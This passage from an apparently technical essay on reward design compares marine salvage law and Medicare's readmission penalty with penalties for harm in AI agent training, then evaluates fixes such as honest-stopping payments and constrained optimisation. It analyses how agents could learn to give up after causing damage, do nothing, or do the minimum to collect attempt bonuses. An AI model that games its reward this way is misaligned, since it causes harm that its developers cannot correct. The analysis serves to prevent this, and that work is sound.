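These results fit Shavell's prediction that firms take on too much risky activity when they can't pay for the harm. They are less informative about care, because small firms' overall record could improve if the most careless ones left the industry and the rest worked exactly as before. They also don't test whether firms take more risk as they approach bankruptcy, which is known as gambling for resurrection. Fewer spills benefit the public either way, but a developer training a single agent can't rely on careless competitors leaving the market.

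## Marine salvage and hospital readmissions as real-world tests

Salvage crews and hospitals have both worked under rules that let good care affect their pay only when something else had gone well. A salvage crew that prevented an oil spill earned nothing for it unless it also saved the ship or cargo. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, penalizes hospitals when too many discharged patients are readmitted, but a patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission. The shipping industry changed its rule, while Medicare kept its own, and researchers still disagree about whether the Medicare penalty led to more deaths.

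### No cure, no pay

A salvor is a person or company that rescues a ship or its cargo from danger. Under the traditional rule of "no cure, no pay", a salvor earns an award only if it saves property, and the award can't exceed the value of what it saved. A salvor that saves nothing bears its own expenses.

The rule did not reward salvors for preventing pollution. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, explains in *International Convention on Salvage* that a salvor who towed a leaking tanker away from a sensitive coast and prevented a major spill got nothing if the ship was then lost.

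There are good reasons for paying salvors only when they succeed. *Is Environmental Salvage an Oxymoron* (Faure and Yu, 2023) summarizes a 1978 argument by William Landes and Richard Posner that the rule keeps salvors trying without requiring courts to measure their effort. Courts can also make up for failed rescues by setting higher awards for successful ones. If a rescue costs $4 million and works one time in four, an award of $16 million lets the salvor break even on average.

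But that remedy fails if the ship and cargo are worth only $10 million, because the award can't exceed their value. A badly damaged tanker may be worth little and still hold enough oil to ruin a coastline.

Salvage rewarded preventing harm, so it was closer to the success-only bonus for clean work than to a success-only penalty. Salvors also pay for their own tugs and crews, while an agent in training usually loses nothing by wasting computing time in a failed run. The main worry was therefore that salvors would refuse unpromising jobs or neglect pollution on them, not that they would cause spills.

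### Articles 13 and 14

In the late 1970s, governments began turning damaged tankers away, so salvors risked losing their award because of a government's decision. *Environmental Salvage* (De la Rue and Anderson, 2012) describes how Britain refused to let the *Christos Bitas* into port in 1978, when the salvors had nearly finished, and the ship ended up at the bottom of the Atlantic. The next year, coastal authorities in the Caribbean ordered salvors to tow the *Atlantic Empress* 300 miles out to sea, where it exploded and sank.

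In 1980, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, changed its standard salvage contract, Lloyd's Open Form, so that a salvor that tried to save a laden oil tanker and failed without negligence could recover its expenses plus up to 15%. Governments extended the idea to other ships in a 1989 treaty, which took effect in 1996. The Centre for International Law's *1989 International Convention on Salvage* (1989) gives the text.

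Article 13 keeps the traditional award and lists ten factors for setting it. One of them, Article 13(1)(b), is the salvor's skill and effort in preventing or limiting environmental damage. The award still depends on saving property and can't exceed the property's value.

Suppose a salvor would earn $5 million for saving a tanker, plus $1 million if it also prevented a spill. Pumping out the oil costs $500,000 and doesn't affect the chance of saving the ship. If that chance is 80%, pumping earns an extra $800,000 on average, which more than covers the expense. If the chance is 30%, pumping earns only $300,000 on average, so the salvor would expect to lose money by doing it. The salvor's expected reward for preventing harm falls with the chance of success, just as an agent's expected penalty does.

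Article 14 adds "special compensation" when a ship threatens the environment. This compensation covers the salvor's expenses even if the ship sinks and the oil escapes. If the salvor prevented or limited the damage, a tribunal can add up to 30% of those expenses, or in some cases up to 100%. The shipowner pays only the amount by which this total exceeds the Article 13 award, and a negligent salvor can lose some or all of that payment.

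The bonus is harder to earn than expenses. Bishop's *The Development of Environmental Salvage and Review of the Salvage Convention 1989* describes a small ship that ran aground in northern Scotland and leaked about 30 tonnes of gas oil. The salvors removed the other 45 tonnes but lost the ship. An appeal arbitrator awarded their expenses, because it had been reasonable to believe there was a threat, but no bonus. The first 30 tonnes had done no damage, so he wasn't convinced that the other 45 would have done any.

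### The *Nagasaki Spirit*

The best-known dispute over Article 14 began in September 1992, when the tanker *Nagasaki Spirit* hit a container ship in the Malacca Strait. According to the CML CMI Database, about 12,000 tonnes of crude oil spilled and caught fire, and only two people from the two crews survived. The salvage company Semco put out the tanker's fire within a week, moved the remaining oil to another ship and returned the tanker to its owners in December.

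Semco had saved property, so it was due an Article 13 award. Two arbitrators disagreed on whether special compensation exceeded that award, according to the House of Lords' *Semco Salvage v. Lancer Navigation Co* (1997). The amounts are in millions of Singapore dollars.

| | First arbitrator | Appeal arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 award | 9.50 | 10.75 |
| Salvor's expenses under Article 14 | 7.66 | 5.22 |
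| Expenses plus 65% for protecting the environment | 12.64 | 8.61 |
| Special compensation due on top of the award | 3.14 | 0 |

A judge later sent the award back for reconsideration, so these amounts were not final, but they show how much depended on the meaning of "expenses". Article 14 allows a "fair rate" for equipment and staff. One of Semco's tugs cost $1,990 a day averaged over the year, or $3,980 a day if it worked half the time. The first arbitrator allowed $16,000 a day, to encourage salvors to stay in business.

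The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a fair rate covers costs, including overheads and keeping equipment ready, but no profit. Any profit had to come from the bonus for protecting the environment. Lord Mustill reasoned that saving property was still the main incentive and that the safety net was enough, since "Lack of success no longer means 'No pay'". Lord Lloyd accepted the strong case for paying professional salvors more than their expenses, but said the treaty's negotiators had not agreed to this.

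Covering a salvor's costs removes the loss from a failed rescue, but it doesn't give the salvor a reason to choose that rescue over a profitable job elsewhere.

### SCOPIC and the proposed environmental award

Article 14 was also slow and expensive to apply. Arbitrators had to examine a salvor's accounts and hear experts argue about hypothetical damage. In 1999, salvors and insurers agreed on a replacement called SCOPIC (Special Compensation P&I Clubs). P&I clubs are mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities, including pollution.

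Under Lloyd's *SCOPIC 2020* (2020), the parties can add the clause to Lloyd's Open Form, and the salvor can then invoke it in writing at any time, whether or not the environment is at risk. From then on, the salvor earns set rates for staff, tugs and equipment, plus a standard 25% bonus. As with Article 14, the shipowner pays only the part of this total that exceeds the Article 13 award. If the award exceeds the total, the salvor gives up a quarter of the difference, which discourages it from invoking the clause in every case.

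The International Salvage Union, the salvors' trade body, went further and proposed a separate award for protecting the environment, which the shipowner would pay even if the ship sank.

The table applies each rule to one tanker, with payments in millions of dollars. The salvor spends $4 million in every case. Saving the ship earns a $5 million award, or $6 million under Article 13(1)(b) if the salvor also prevents a spill. The Article 14 bonus is 30%. The salvor invokes SCOPIC on the first day, and the SCOPIC rates come to $4 million before the bonus. The proposed environmental award is $5 million, which we assume a tribunal would pay only for results.

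| Rule | Ship saved, spill prevented | Ship saved, oil spilled | Ship lost, spill prevented | Ship lost, oil spilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cure, no pay, ignoring pollution | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Article 13 alone | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 4 |
| SCOPIC | 5.75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate environmental award | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the salvor is sure it can prevent the spill but has only a 30% chance of saving the ship. Under Article 13 alone, it expects to earn $1.8 million for a job that costs $4 million, so it should refuse. The expected payment rises to about $5.4 million under Articles 13 and 14 together, or about $5.2 million with SCOPIC, and either is enough to make the job worthwhile.

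The rules differ more once the ship can no longer be saved. Preventing the spill then earns the salvor an extra $1.2 million under Article 14 and $5 million under the proposed award, but nothing extra under SCOPIC, because its bonus is the same whether or not the oil spills. SCOPIC's payments give the salvor a reason to take the job, but other controls have to ensure that it does the job well. The salvor must use its best endeavours to prevent pollution, it can lose payment through fault or neglect, and the owner can send a representative to watch the work.

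This matters for training agents because rewarding an agent for attempting a task does not penalize it for the harm it does. A fixed reward for every attempt could stop an agent from avoiding hard tasks, but the agent would still lose nothing by causing damage in a failed run.

SCOPIC's negotiators knowingly gave up precision. Bishop explains that the Article 14 bonus had averaged 26% in arbitrated cases, so the negotiators fixed it at 25% for every case to avoid arguments about what the salvor had prevented.

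Paying by the day can also reward slow work. To limit this, the owner can end SCOPIC payments with at least five days' notice, unless the authorities prevent the salvor from removing its equipment. The bills can still be very large. De la Rue and Anderson put the expected SCOPIC bill at about $95 million for the container ship *Rena*, which ran aground off New Zealand in 2011 and later broke in two. The salvors reduced the threat of pollution and recovered some containers, but under the traditional rule they could have earned no more than the value of the property they saved.

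The argument over a separate award was partly about who would pay for it. Insurers of ships and cargo pay Article 13 awards, including the part that rewards salvors for preventing pollution. The P&I clubs pay under Article 14 and SCOPIC, and would have paid the new award. London's property insurers supported a change in principle, while the clubs and shipowners opposed it.

Measurement was also a problem. De la Rue, a shipping lawyer, and Anderson, who worked for a P&I club, point out that estimating the cost of an actual spill can take years, and that valuing one that never happened is harder still. Bishop, who favoured the change, replies that arbitrators already estimate what would have happened to a ship without help, and could do the same for pollution. The Comité Maritime International, an association that drafts maritime treaties, rejected the proposal in 2012.

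Damage is easier to assess for a developer training an agent in a sandbox than it is in marine salvage, because the developer can count the files the agent deleted and rerun the task to see what happens when the agent behaves differently. The difficulty of valuing an avoided spill is therefore a weak argument against penalizing an agent for damage in failed runs, at least when the damage is easy to count.

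### Whether salvors turned jobs down

Nobody seems to have counted the rescues salvors refused under the old rule. The evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from people with a financial interest. Li, a member of the International Salvage Union's executive committee, says the prospect of no pay deterred salvors from helping damaged tankers. Peter-Davies, a solicitor, writes that SCOPIC made contractors less reluctant to take on very dangerous or low-value jobs.

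Even the facts of the famous cases are disputed. Bishop cites the *Christos Bitas* and the *Atlantic Empress* as cases in which salvors could not even recover their expenses. De la Rue and Anderson say the salvors lost money in neither case, and mention a voluntary payment for their success in avoiding pollution. After the *Amoco Cadiz* caused a huge spill off Brittany in 1978, critics claimed that a salvage tug had delayed while the parties haggled over terms, but a US court later found that the salvors had done their best throughout.

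The most convincing evidence comes from the insurers, because they had to pay for the remedy. When they divided the cost of the 1980 safety net, property insurers agreed to keep paying higher awards for pollution work, although their policies didn't cover pollution. According to de la Rue and Anderson, this reflected a shared view that salvors relying on the safety net took on jobs they would not, or might not, otherwise have taken. The insurers presumably believed that some ships were being lost because salvors were paid only when they succeeded, but we can't infer from this how many.

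Figures for the use of SCOPIC are better, though the sources don't quite agree.

| Source | Period | Lloyd's Open Form cases | SCOPIC invoked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | August 1999 to April 2011 | 1,085 | 255 | 24% |
| Li | 1999 to about 2016 | 1,473 | 332 | 23% |
| Lloyd's yearly figures | 2000 to 2010 | 1,137 | 204 | 18% |
| Lloyd's yearly figures | 2025 | 27 | 7 | 26% |

The third row is the total of the yearly figures in Lloyd's *Current Forms and Documents*, and the last row comes from Lloyd's more recent table. Leaving out 122 yacht cases raises the share in the third row to 20%, which explains some of the difference from Bishop's figure.

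Salvors therefore invoke the SCOPIC clause in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. That share probably reflects how many ships were low in value or risky to salvage, more than how many would have been left to sink without the clause. Once the parties have included SCOPIC in the contract, Article 14 no longer applies, so a salvor that doesn't invoke the clause has no protection. For the tanker in the table, a salvor would do better to invoke it unless the chance of saving the ship was above 95%. If saving a more valuable ship would earn $20 million, invoking the clause would cost the salvor $3.75 million after a success, and the salvor would do better not to invoke it once the chance of success passed 57%.

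The traditional contract has become rare. Lloyd's recorded 178 new cases in 1990 and 27 in 2025. According to the International Salvage Union's *2025 Annual Review* (2026), its members earned $50 million under Lloyd's Open Form in 2025 and $93 million from emergency work under other contracts, some of which pay by the day. SCOPIC brought in only $1.2 million.

In marine salvage, experienced people expected success-only pay to discourage care on unpromising jobs, and they paid to change it. But a salvor reads the contract, estimates the chance of success and can decline the job. An agent in training usually can't refuse a task, and it learns its habits from the scores of past runs. The history of salvage therefore can't show whether training would produce the same response, or how strong it would be.

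### A penalty that death cancels

Hospitals provide a closer match, because Medicare penalises them for a harmful outcome, readmission, and a patient's death can prevent the penalty. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and penalties began in October 2012. Medicare cuts a hospital's payments if more of its patients return within 30 days of discharge than it would expect for similar patients. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added other conditions. The maximum cut was 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 3% from the third.

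The readmission rate includes only patients who leave hospital alive. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 people with heart failure and 220 return within 30 days, a rate of 22%. If 10 of those 220 had died at home before returning, the rate would have been 21%, and the hospital would have looked better. A death before readmission removes the penalty for a bad discharge, much as failing a task removes the penalty for harm when that penalty applies only if the agent succeeds.

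The incentive can matter even if no doctor wants this. Hospital managers might ask staff to treat more returning patients in the emergency department, or to keep them under observation without admitting them. Most of those patients would be fine, but a few might have needed a bed on a ward. The hospital's readmission figures would improve without anyone weighing a death against a penalty. The programme could also save lives if hospitals responded with better discharge plans and earlier follow-up appointments.

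Medicare penalizes deaths separately, but less heavily than readmissions. In the 2014 financial year, its value-based purchasing programme withheld 1.25% of hospital payments and redistributed the money according to a quality score. Death rates for the same three conditions made up a quarter of the score, so about 0.3% of payments depended on them. The maximum readmission penalty that year was 2%, more than six times as much. These amounts aren't strictly comparable, because a hospital with a high quality score could earn back more than Medicare had withheld, and most hospitals penalized for readmissions lost far less than the maximum. Hospitals also have strong reasons to keep patients alive that are unrelated to Medicare's payments.

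### Whether more patients died

An early warning came from Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) in *JAMA Cardiology*, who followed about 115,000 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for patients' risks, readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% after penalties began. Deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Critics had feared this pattern, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effects from those of everything else that changed.

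Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA*, tried to account for earlier trends. They divided about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 into four 30-month periods: two before Congress created the programme, one between its creation and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. They tested whether deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than before. The table shows the change from each period to the next, in percentage points.

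| Condition | Before the programme | After its announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

For heart attacks, deaths after discharge fell slightly when Congress announced the programme and didn't change significantly when penalties began. The increases in deaths for heart failure and pneumonia were mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, the group the incentive would be expected to harm.

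In the same study, however, the start of penalties was not associated with a significant increase in deaths for any of the three conditions when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission. A count that begins at discharge leaves out patients who die in hospital. If more dying patients go home or to a hospice, deaths after discharge rise even if the total stays the same. Measures of an agent's performance that leave out failed runs have a similar weakness.

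Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Network Open*, examined similar Medicare records from 2006 to 2014 and found no sign that the programme had increased deaths. Among heart failure patients, deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%, while deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. But the rise had begun before the programme, at about 0.004 percentage points a month after adjustment. This monthly trend didn't change when Congress announced the programme or when penalties started, whereas readmissions began falling faster after the announcement.

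The two teams disagree partly because they used different methods. Wadhera and colleagues compared the rise in deaths between long periods with one earlier rise. If deaths were already climbing at an increasing rate for some other reason, they could have attributed the acceleration to the programme. Khera and colleagues looked for a change of direction at two specific dates, so they could have missed a response that built up slowly as hospitals changed their routines.

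The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, also concluded in its June 2018 report that the programme had reduced readmissions without increasing deaths. It argued that hospitals were admitting fewer people with mild illness, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to die. After adjusting for this, it found that death rates had fallen.

That adjustment depends on how hospitals record illness, which changed in the same years. Medicare began accepting more diagnoses on each claim shortly after Congress created the programme, which made patients look sicker on paper. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that this change accounted for about half of the apparent fall in readmissions. It could also make adjusted death rates look better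 than they were.

Comparing hospitals with one another avoids some of these problems. If preventing readmissions caused deaths, deaths should have risen most at the hospitals where readmissions fell most. Dharmarajan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge*, found that hospitals that reduced readmissions more tended to have slightly better trends in deaths, though the correlations were very weak (about 0.07 for heart failure and heart attacks, and 0.11 for pneumonia). Well-run hospitals may improve on both measures, which could hide some harm.

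*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) used a stronger design, comparing the responses of hospitals that stood to lose different amounts under the programme's formula. (This Gupta is an economist, not the cardiologist who led the heart failure study.) He attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties, and found that deaths from heart attacks fell too. About half of the reduction in readmissions came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

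On balance, the evidence doesn't establish that the programme increased deaths, although this is less certain for heart failure than for heart attacks. It does show that hospitals changed whom they admitted when a penalty depended on admission, which is a useful warning for anyone training an agent. The lack of a clear rise in deaths is less reassuring than it looks, because professional duties, conscience and the threat of lawsuits discourage doctors from exploiting a gap in a payment formula. An agent may have only the restraint it learned from its other training.

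## Ways to charge for harm without rewarding failure or inaction

A good fix must lower the score of a failed run that did harm, leave an agent that has already done harm better off finishing than giving up, and avoid teaching a half-trained agent to do nothing. An unconditional penalty meets the first two requirements but can fail the third, as it did in SafeLife. A success-only penalty is less likely to teach inaction, but it ignores harm in failed runs and makes finishing worse than giving up once harm exceeds b/λ.

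Most of the examples below use a prize of 10 points for finishing and a penalty of 1 point per unit of harm.

### Paying an agent to stop honestly

A developer can keep the unconditional penalty and give an agent that expects to fail a better option than carrying on. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a simple version for question answering, which they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when

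p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave nearly half as many wrong answers and lost only about one correct answer in a hundred. A penalty of 10 removed more wrong answers, but the model also gave up on many problems it could have solved.

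On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 abstained every time. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't affect training, and it shows how much the scheme rewards abstention. A correct answer then earns 21, "I don't know" earns 20 and a wrong answer earns 0, so abstaining earns 95% as much as being right.

Even so, abstaining every time was a mistake. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20 per wrong answer, it averaged 0.559, while a model that always abstains scores 0. The same starting model could therefore have learned a much better policy, but training got stuck. The λ = 10 run nearly got stuck too, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

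Stating the penalty in the prompt was less effective than training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models rarely abstained, and they made about as many mistakes when the penalty was 100 points as when it was 1. Most of these models are more than a year old, so newer ones may respond better.

A model that says "I don't know" has done no damage, but an agent may have deleted files before it stops. For agents, the developer would have to keep the penalty for harm and add a separate payment:

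R = bS + sQ − λH

Here Q is 1 if the agent stops without finishing and accurately reports what it did, and s is the payment for doing so. If s is 2, an agent that has caused 12 units of harm scores −2 if it finishes, −10 if it stops and reports honestly, and −12 if it fails without an honest report. Ignoring any further harm, the agent should carry on if its chance of success is above 20%.

This reward has to be small, because an agent could get it by stopping immediately. When s is 2, an agent that succeeds less than one time in five would do better by never trying. A developer could avoid this by adding the reward only after the agent is reasonably good at the task.

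### Dividing the penalty by the chance of success

Legal economists have a standard remedy for penalties that wrongdoers often escape. Shavell explains that if injurers pay for harm h only with probability q, courts can raise damages to h/q so that injurers pay h on average. Gary Becker made a related argument about criminal fines in 1968, and Polinsky and Shavell applied the idea to punitive damages in 1998.

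A developer could likewise divide a success-only penalty by the chance of success, p. Expected reward becomes

p(b − (λ/p)·E[H given success]) = pb − λ·E[H given success].

One more unit of harm in every run now lowers expected reward by λ, whatever p is. If λ is 1 and p is 0.5, a successful run loses 2 points per unit of harm and a failed run loses nothing, so the average loss is 1 point per unit.

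But this repair makes giving up more attractive. The break-even harm falls from b/λ to pb/λ, or from 10 units to 5 in this example.

| Harm already done | Finishing, original penalty | Finishing, penalty divided by p | Stopping, either penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 12 | −2 | −14 | 0 |

After 6 units of harm, the agent used to gain 4 points by finishing and now loses 2. On a task with a 10% chance of success, finishing would break even at 1 unit of harm.

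The option of giving up also limits how much the larger penalty can deter an agent, much as having few assets limits how much liability can deter an injurer. An agent that does harm and then fails on purpose scores 0, so it loses only its expected prize, pb. With p at 0.5, using a method that does 20 units of harm should lower the agent's expected score by 20 points, but it lowers it by at most 5.

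In a GRPO group, this can discourage success. Suppose one rollout in 16 succeeds, after causing 1 unit of harm, and the trainer sets the penalty using the observed success rate. The penalty is 16 points, so the success scores −6 while every failure scores 0. The successful rollout's advantage is −3.87, so training strongly discourages the only rollout that completed the task.

Dividing by p also brings back the inaction problem. The half-trained agent from the SafeLife discussion, which earned 1 point on one attempt in five and did 3 units of harm per attempt at 0.1 points each, would again average −0.1 points (0.2 − 0.3). If harm happens only in failed runs, no multiplier helps, because the penalty being multiplied is zero.

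Shavell's argument is meant for cases in which courts can't identify the injurer or victims don't sue. A developer can usually see the damage in a failed run and penalize it directly. Dividing the penalty by the probability of detection is more useful for harm that a monitor misses. If the monitor catches half of all harm regardless of the outcome, doubling an unconditional penalty restores the average penalty, and finishing still adds 10 points. But it also doubles the penalty for each false alarm, which limits its use here as it does for detected cheating.

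### Separate penalties for failed runs

A developer can penalize harm less in failed runs than in successful ones. If successful runs lose λ per unit of harm and failed runs lose a smaller amount, μ, finishing beats giving up by b − (λ − μ)H. For the half-trained agent, a μ of 0.05 moves the break-even point from 10 units of harm to 20. An attempt earns an average of 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.02, so trying is still slightly better than doing nothing. The developer could raise μ towards λ as the agent improves.

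Existing systems with separate penalties for failed runs mostly use them to discourage wasted effort. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. A judging model scores each answer from 0 to 1. Failed runs lose 0.1 for stopping after fewer than three tool calls, and another 0.1 for repeating phrases that indicate stalled reasoning. Runs lose 0.1 for repeated searches even when the answer is right.

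The penalty for stopping early discourages inaction, and a successful agent can still finish quickly. But the total reward can't go below zero, so the penalties have no effect on the worst failures. A partly correct answer worth 0.3 drops to 0.2 if the agent got stuck in a loop, while a completely wrong answer scores 0 with or without the loop.

Tai and colleagues added the floor so that a run that makes several tool calls in one round, which scores 0, wouldn't outrank a valid run. They could have given such runs −0.5 instead. The four possible deductions add up to 0.4, so every valid run would still have scored higher without a floor.

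They didn't test the penalties separately, and incorrect runs used more tool calls than correct ones at every step they plotted. They also limited failed runs more directly, by capping all runs at 25 rounds, then 50, then 75. Collecting the rollouts took 14.8 minutes per step under the first cap and 25.3 minutes afterwards. A comparison run that allowed 75 rounds from the start did about as well early on and then got worse. A cap limits the resources a failed run can use and leaves its score unchanged, but it does little to prevent damage, which a single command can cause.

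Length penalties have a similar problem with inaction, because a model can shorten its wrong answers by not trying. The Kimi k1.5 rule deals with this by penalizing long wrong answers without rewarding short ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, do the same, but count a wrong answer as long if it exceeds the group's average length. If answers average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, their settings give these rewards:

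| Answer | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

A correct answer always scores at least 0.7, so an agent never gains by withholding one. The rule still leaves some incentive to give up. If a problem needs 4,000 tokens, trying it scores better on average than giving a quick wrong answer only when the chance of success is above about 15%.

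When Jiang and colleagues applied this rule from the start to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five test sets fell from 63.0% to 62.9%, and answers became a fifth shorter. When they applied it after training the model with a different reward for correct reasoning, the best of four runs reached 68.4% at about the same length. Lee and colleagues blamed a collapse on continuous length penalties for wrong answers, though they found stepwise penalties stable. Neither of Jiang and colleagues' results looks like that collapse, but they excluded checkpoints with unusual answer lengths when choosing which to report, so their results might not show a later collapse.

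Penalizing some failures can also reinforce others. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of −1 to answers that exceed the length limit and 0 to other wrong answers. In a group with one correct answer (rewarded 1), four ordinary wrong ones and three overlong ones, the average reward is −0.25. The ordinary wrong answers are above average, so training makes them more likely.

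DEPO sets any positive advantage for a wrong answer to zero and raises any negative advantage for a correct answer to the smallest positive value in the group. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 71.3% under ordinary GRPO, and answers were 36% shorter. DEPO also reduces the weight of reasoning that comes after the model has found the answer, so the change in advantages accounts for only part of these results.

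Only the first half of DEPO's correction is suitable for penalties on damage. When every run in a group fails, that half would stop an unconditional penalty from reinforcing the harmless failures, while still discouraging harm. The other half would reinforce a successful run even if it had wiped a disk.

### Penalties that follow the success rate

The Adaptive Length Penalty of Xiang and colleagues applies to right and wrong answers alike, but it shrinks as a problem gets harder. In full, the reward is

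reward = C − β · N · max(p, 1/K)

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, N is the answer's length, β sets the size of the penalty, and p is the share of the K rollouts that were correct. The 1/K keeps a small penalty in place when every rollout fails.

If harm replaced length in this formula, the average penalty per unit of harm would be about λp, the same as under a success-only penalty, but the agent would have less reason to give up. With p at 0.5, an agent that has done 12 units of harm scores 10 − 6 = 4 if it finishes and −6 if it stops. Finishing is worth the full 10 points however much harm the agent has done. This is a clear improvement on a success-only penalty, although the penalty for harm is still too small on hard tasks.

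If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the length term pushes towards shorter answers at full strength when every answer in a group is wrong, even though it was supposed to be mildest on the hardest problems.

Some methods use the success rate to decide which runs to penalize at all. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, describe a rule with three levels of difficulty. With 16 rollouts and a threshold of 80%, it would work like this:

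| Correct answers out of 16 | Answers that lose points for length |
|---|---|
| 13 to 16 | Long correct ones |
| 9 to 12 | Long correct ones |
| 4 to 8 | Long wrong ones |
| 0 to 3 | None, or those that exceed a standard limit |

The rule sets the reference length differently in the top two rows. The deduction starts at that length and reaches 0.5 at twice that length. One more success, 9 instead of 8, moves the penalty from the long wrong answers to the long correct ones. That may be tolerable for wasted tokens, but if a developer used the rule for deleted files, it would not penalize deletions in failed runs on easy tasks or in nearly all runs on the hardest ones.

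*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) takes a simpler approach, keeping the length penalty off until the group's accuracy reaches a threshold, then increasing it as accuracy rises. Like the pass-rate condition in MiMo-V2.6, this works better for penalizing length than for penalizing damage, because the penalty would never switch on for tasks that stay hard.

### A limit on average harm

Instead of choosing a price for harm, a developer can choose how much harm to allow. A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the average of some cost below a limit, c. If the average covers every run, harm in failed runs counts in full. A common way to train the agent is to use an unconditional penalty and adjust its size after each batch:

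new λ = old λ + η × (average harm − c), but never below zero

The penalty rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it. The step size, η, controls how fast the penalty changes.

The adjustment can overshoot. For the half-trained agent with a prize of 1 and 3 units of harm per attempt, trying is worth 0.2 − 3λ, which is negative once λ passes 0.067. Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is 0.5 units and η is 0.1. The first batch raises λ to 0.25. If the agent then stops trying, λ falls by 0.05 per batch, so trying becomes worthwhile again only after four more batches. A real agent would change more gradually, but one that has almost stopped trying has very few successes to learn from.

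*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) reverses the constraint to protect accuracy. Its length penalty rises while the model's accuracy is above a reference level and relaxes when accuracy falls below it. This worked with a sensible reference level, but when the level was too low, the model could collapse because the penalty kept growing long after it had started to do damage. A developer could protect an agent's completion rate in the same way while reducing harm. This would guard against inaction, but it would also weaken the penalty for harm whenever the completion rate fell below the reference level.

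A limit on average harm can also allow a few very harmful runs. Ninety-nine harmless runs and one that does 50 units of harm average 0.5 units, the same as 100 runs that each do 0.5 units. If the worst cases matter most, the developer needs a separate limit on how often serious harm occurs.

### Starting deposits

A developer could give the agent some points at the start of each run and take them away if it causes harm, much as a regulator can claim a firm's bond. The effect depends on the rest of the reward. If every run starts with 5 points and the penalty applies whether or not the agent succeeds, the 5 points are a constant and cancel out of the advantages. With a success-only penalty, the points don't help either, because the agent keeps them after a failed run whatever harm it caused.

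A deposit matters when the reward has a floor, because it gives the agent something to lose. The table uses an unconditional penalty and a floor at zero.

| Run | No deposit | Deposit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 10 | 15 |
| Success after 12 units of harm | 0 | 3 |
| Clean failure | 0 | 5 |
| Failure after 3 units of harm | 0 | 2 |
| Failure after 12 units of harm | 0 | 0 |

With the deposit, harm lowers the score of a failed run until the 5 points are gone, and finishing after 12 units of harm scores higher than giving up. Subtracting 5 from every score in the last column shows that the deposit only moves the floor from 0 to −5, so a developer who can change the floor doesn't need a deposit.

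A bonus also changes incentives if only some runs receive it. Adding 0.2 points for each genuine attempt would raise the half-trained agent's average from −0.1 to 0.1, so it would keep trying. Article 14 does something similar for salvors by covering their expenses when a rescue fails. But the developer has to define a genuine attempt, and an agent could learn to do only the minimum, such as making three useless tool calls and then stopping if three are enough to qualify.

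### The repairs compared

The table assumes that the developer can measure harm in failed runs, and D stands for the size of the deposit.

| Repair | Harm lowers the score of a failed run | Finishing beats giving up after harm | Avoids teaching inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only penalty (no repair) | No | Only below b/λ | Usually |
| Unconditional penalty | Yes | Yes | Not always, especially early in training |
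| Unconditional penalty with pay for honest stopping | Yes | Yes, if the payment is below the prize | Only if the payment is small |
| Success-only penalty divided by p | No | Only below pb/λ | No better than an unconditional penalty |
| Smaller penalty on failed runs (μ) | Yes, at a lower price | Below b/(λ − μ) | Yes, if μ is low enough |
| Penalty on all runs, scaled by success rate | Yes, but weakly on hard tasks | Yes | Usually |
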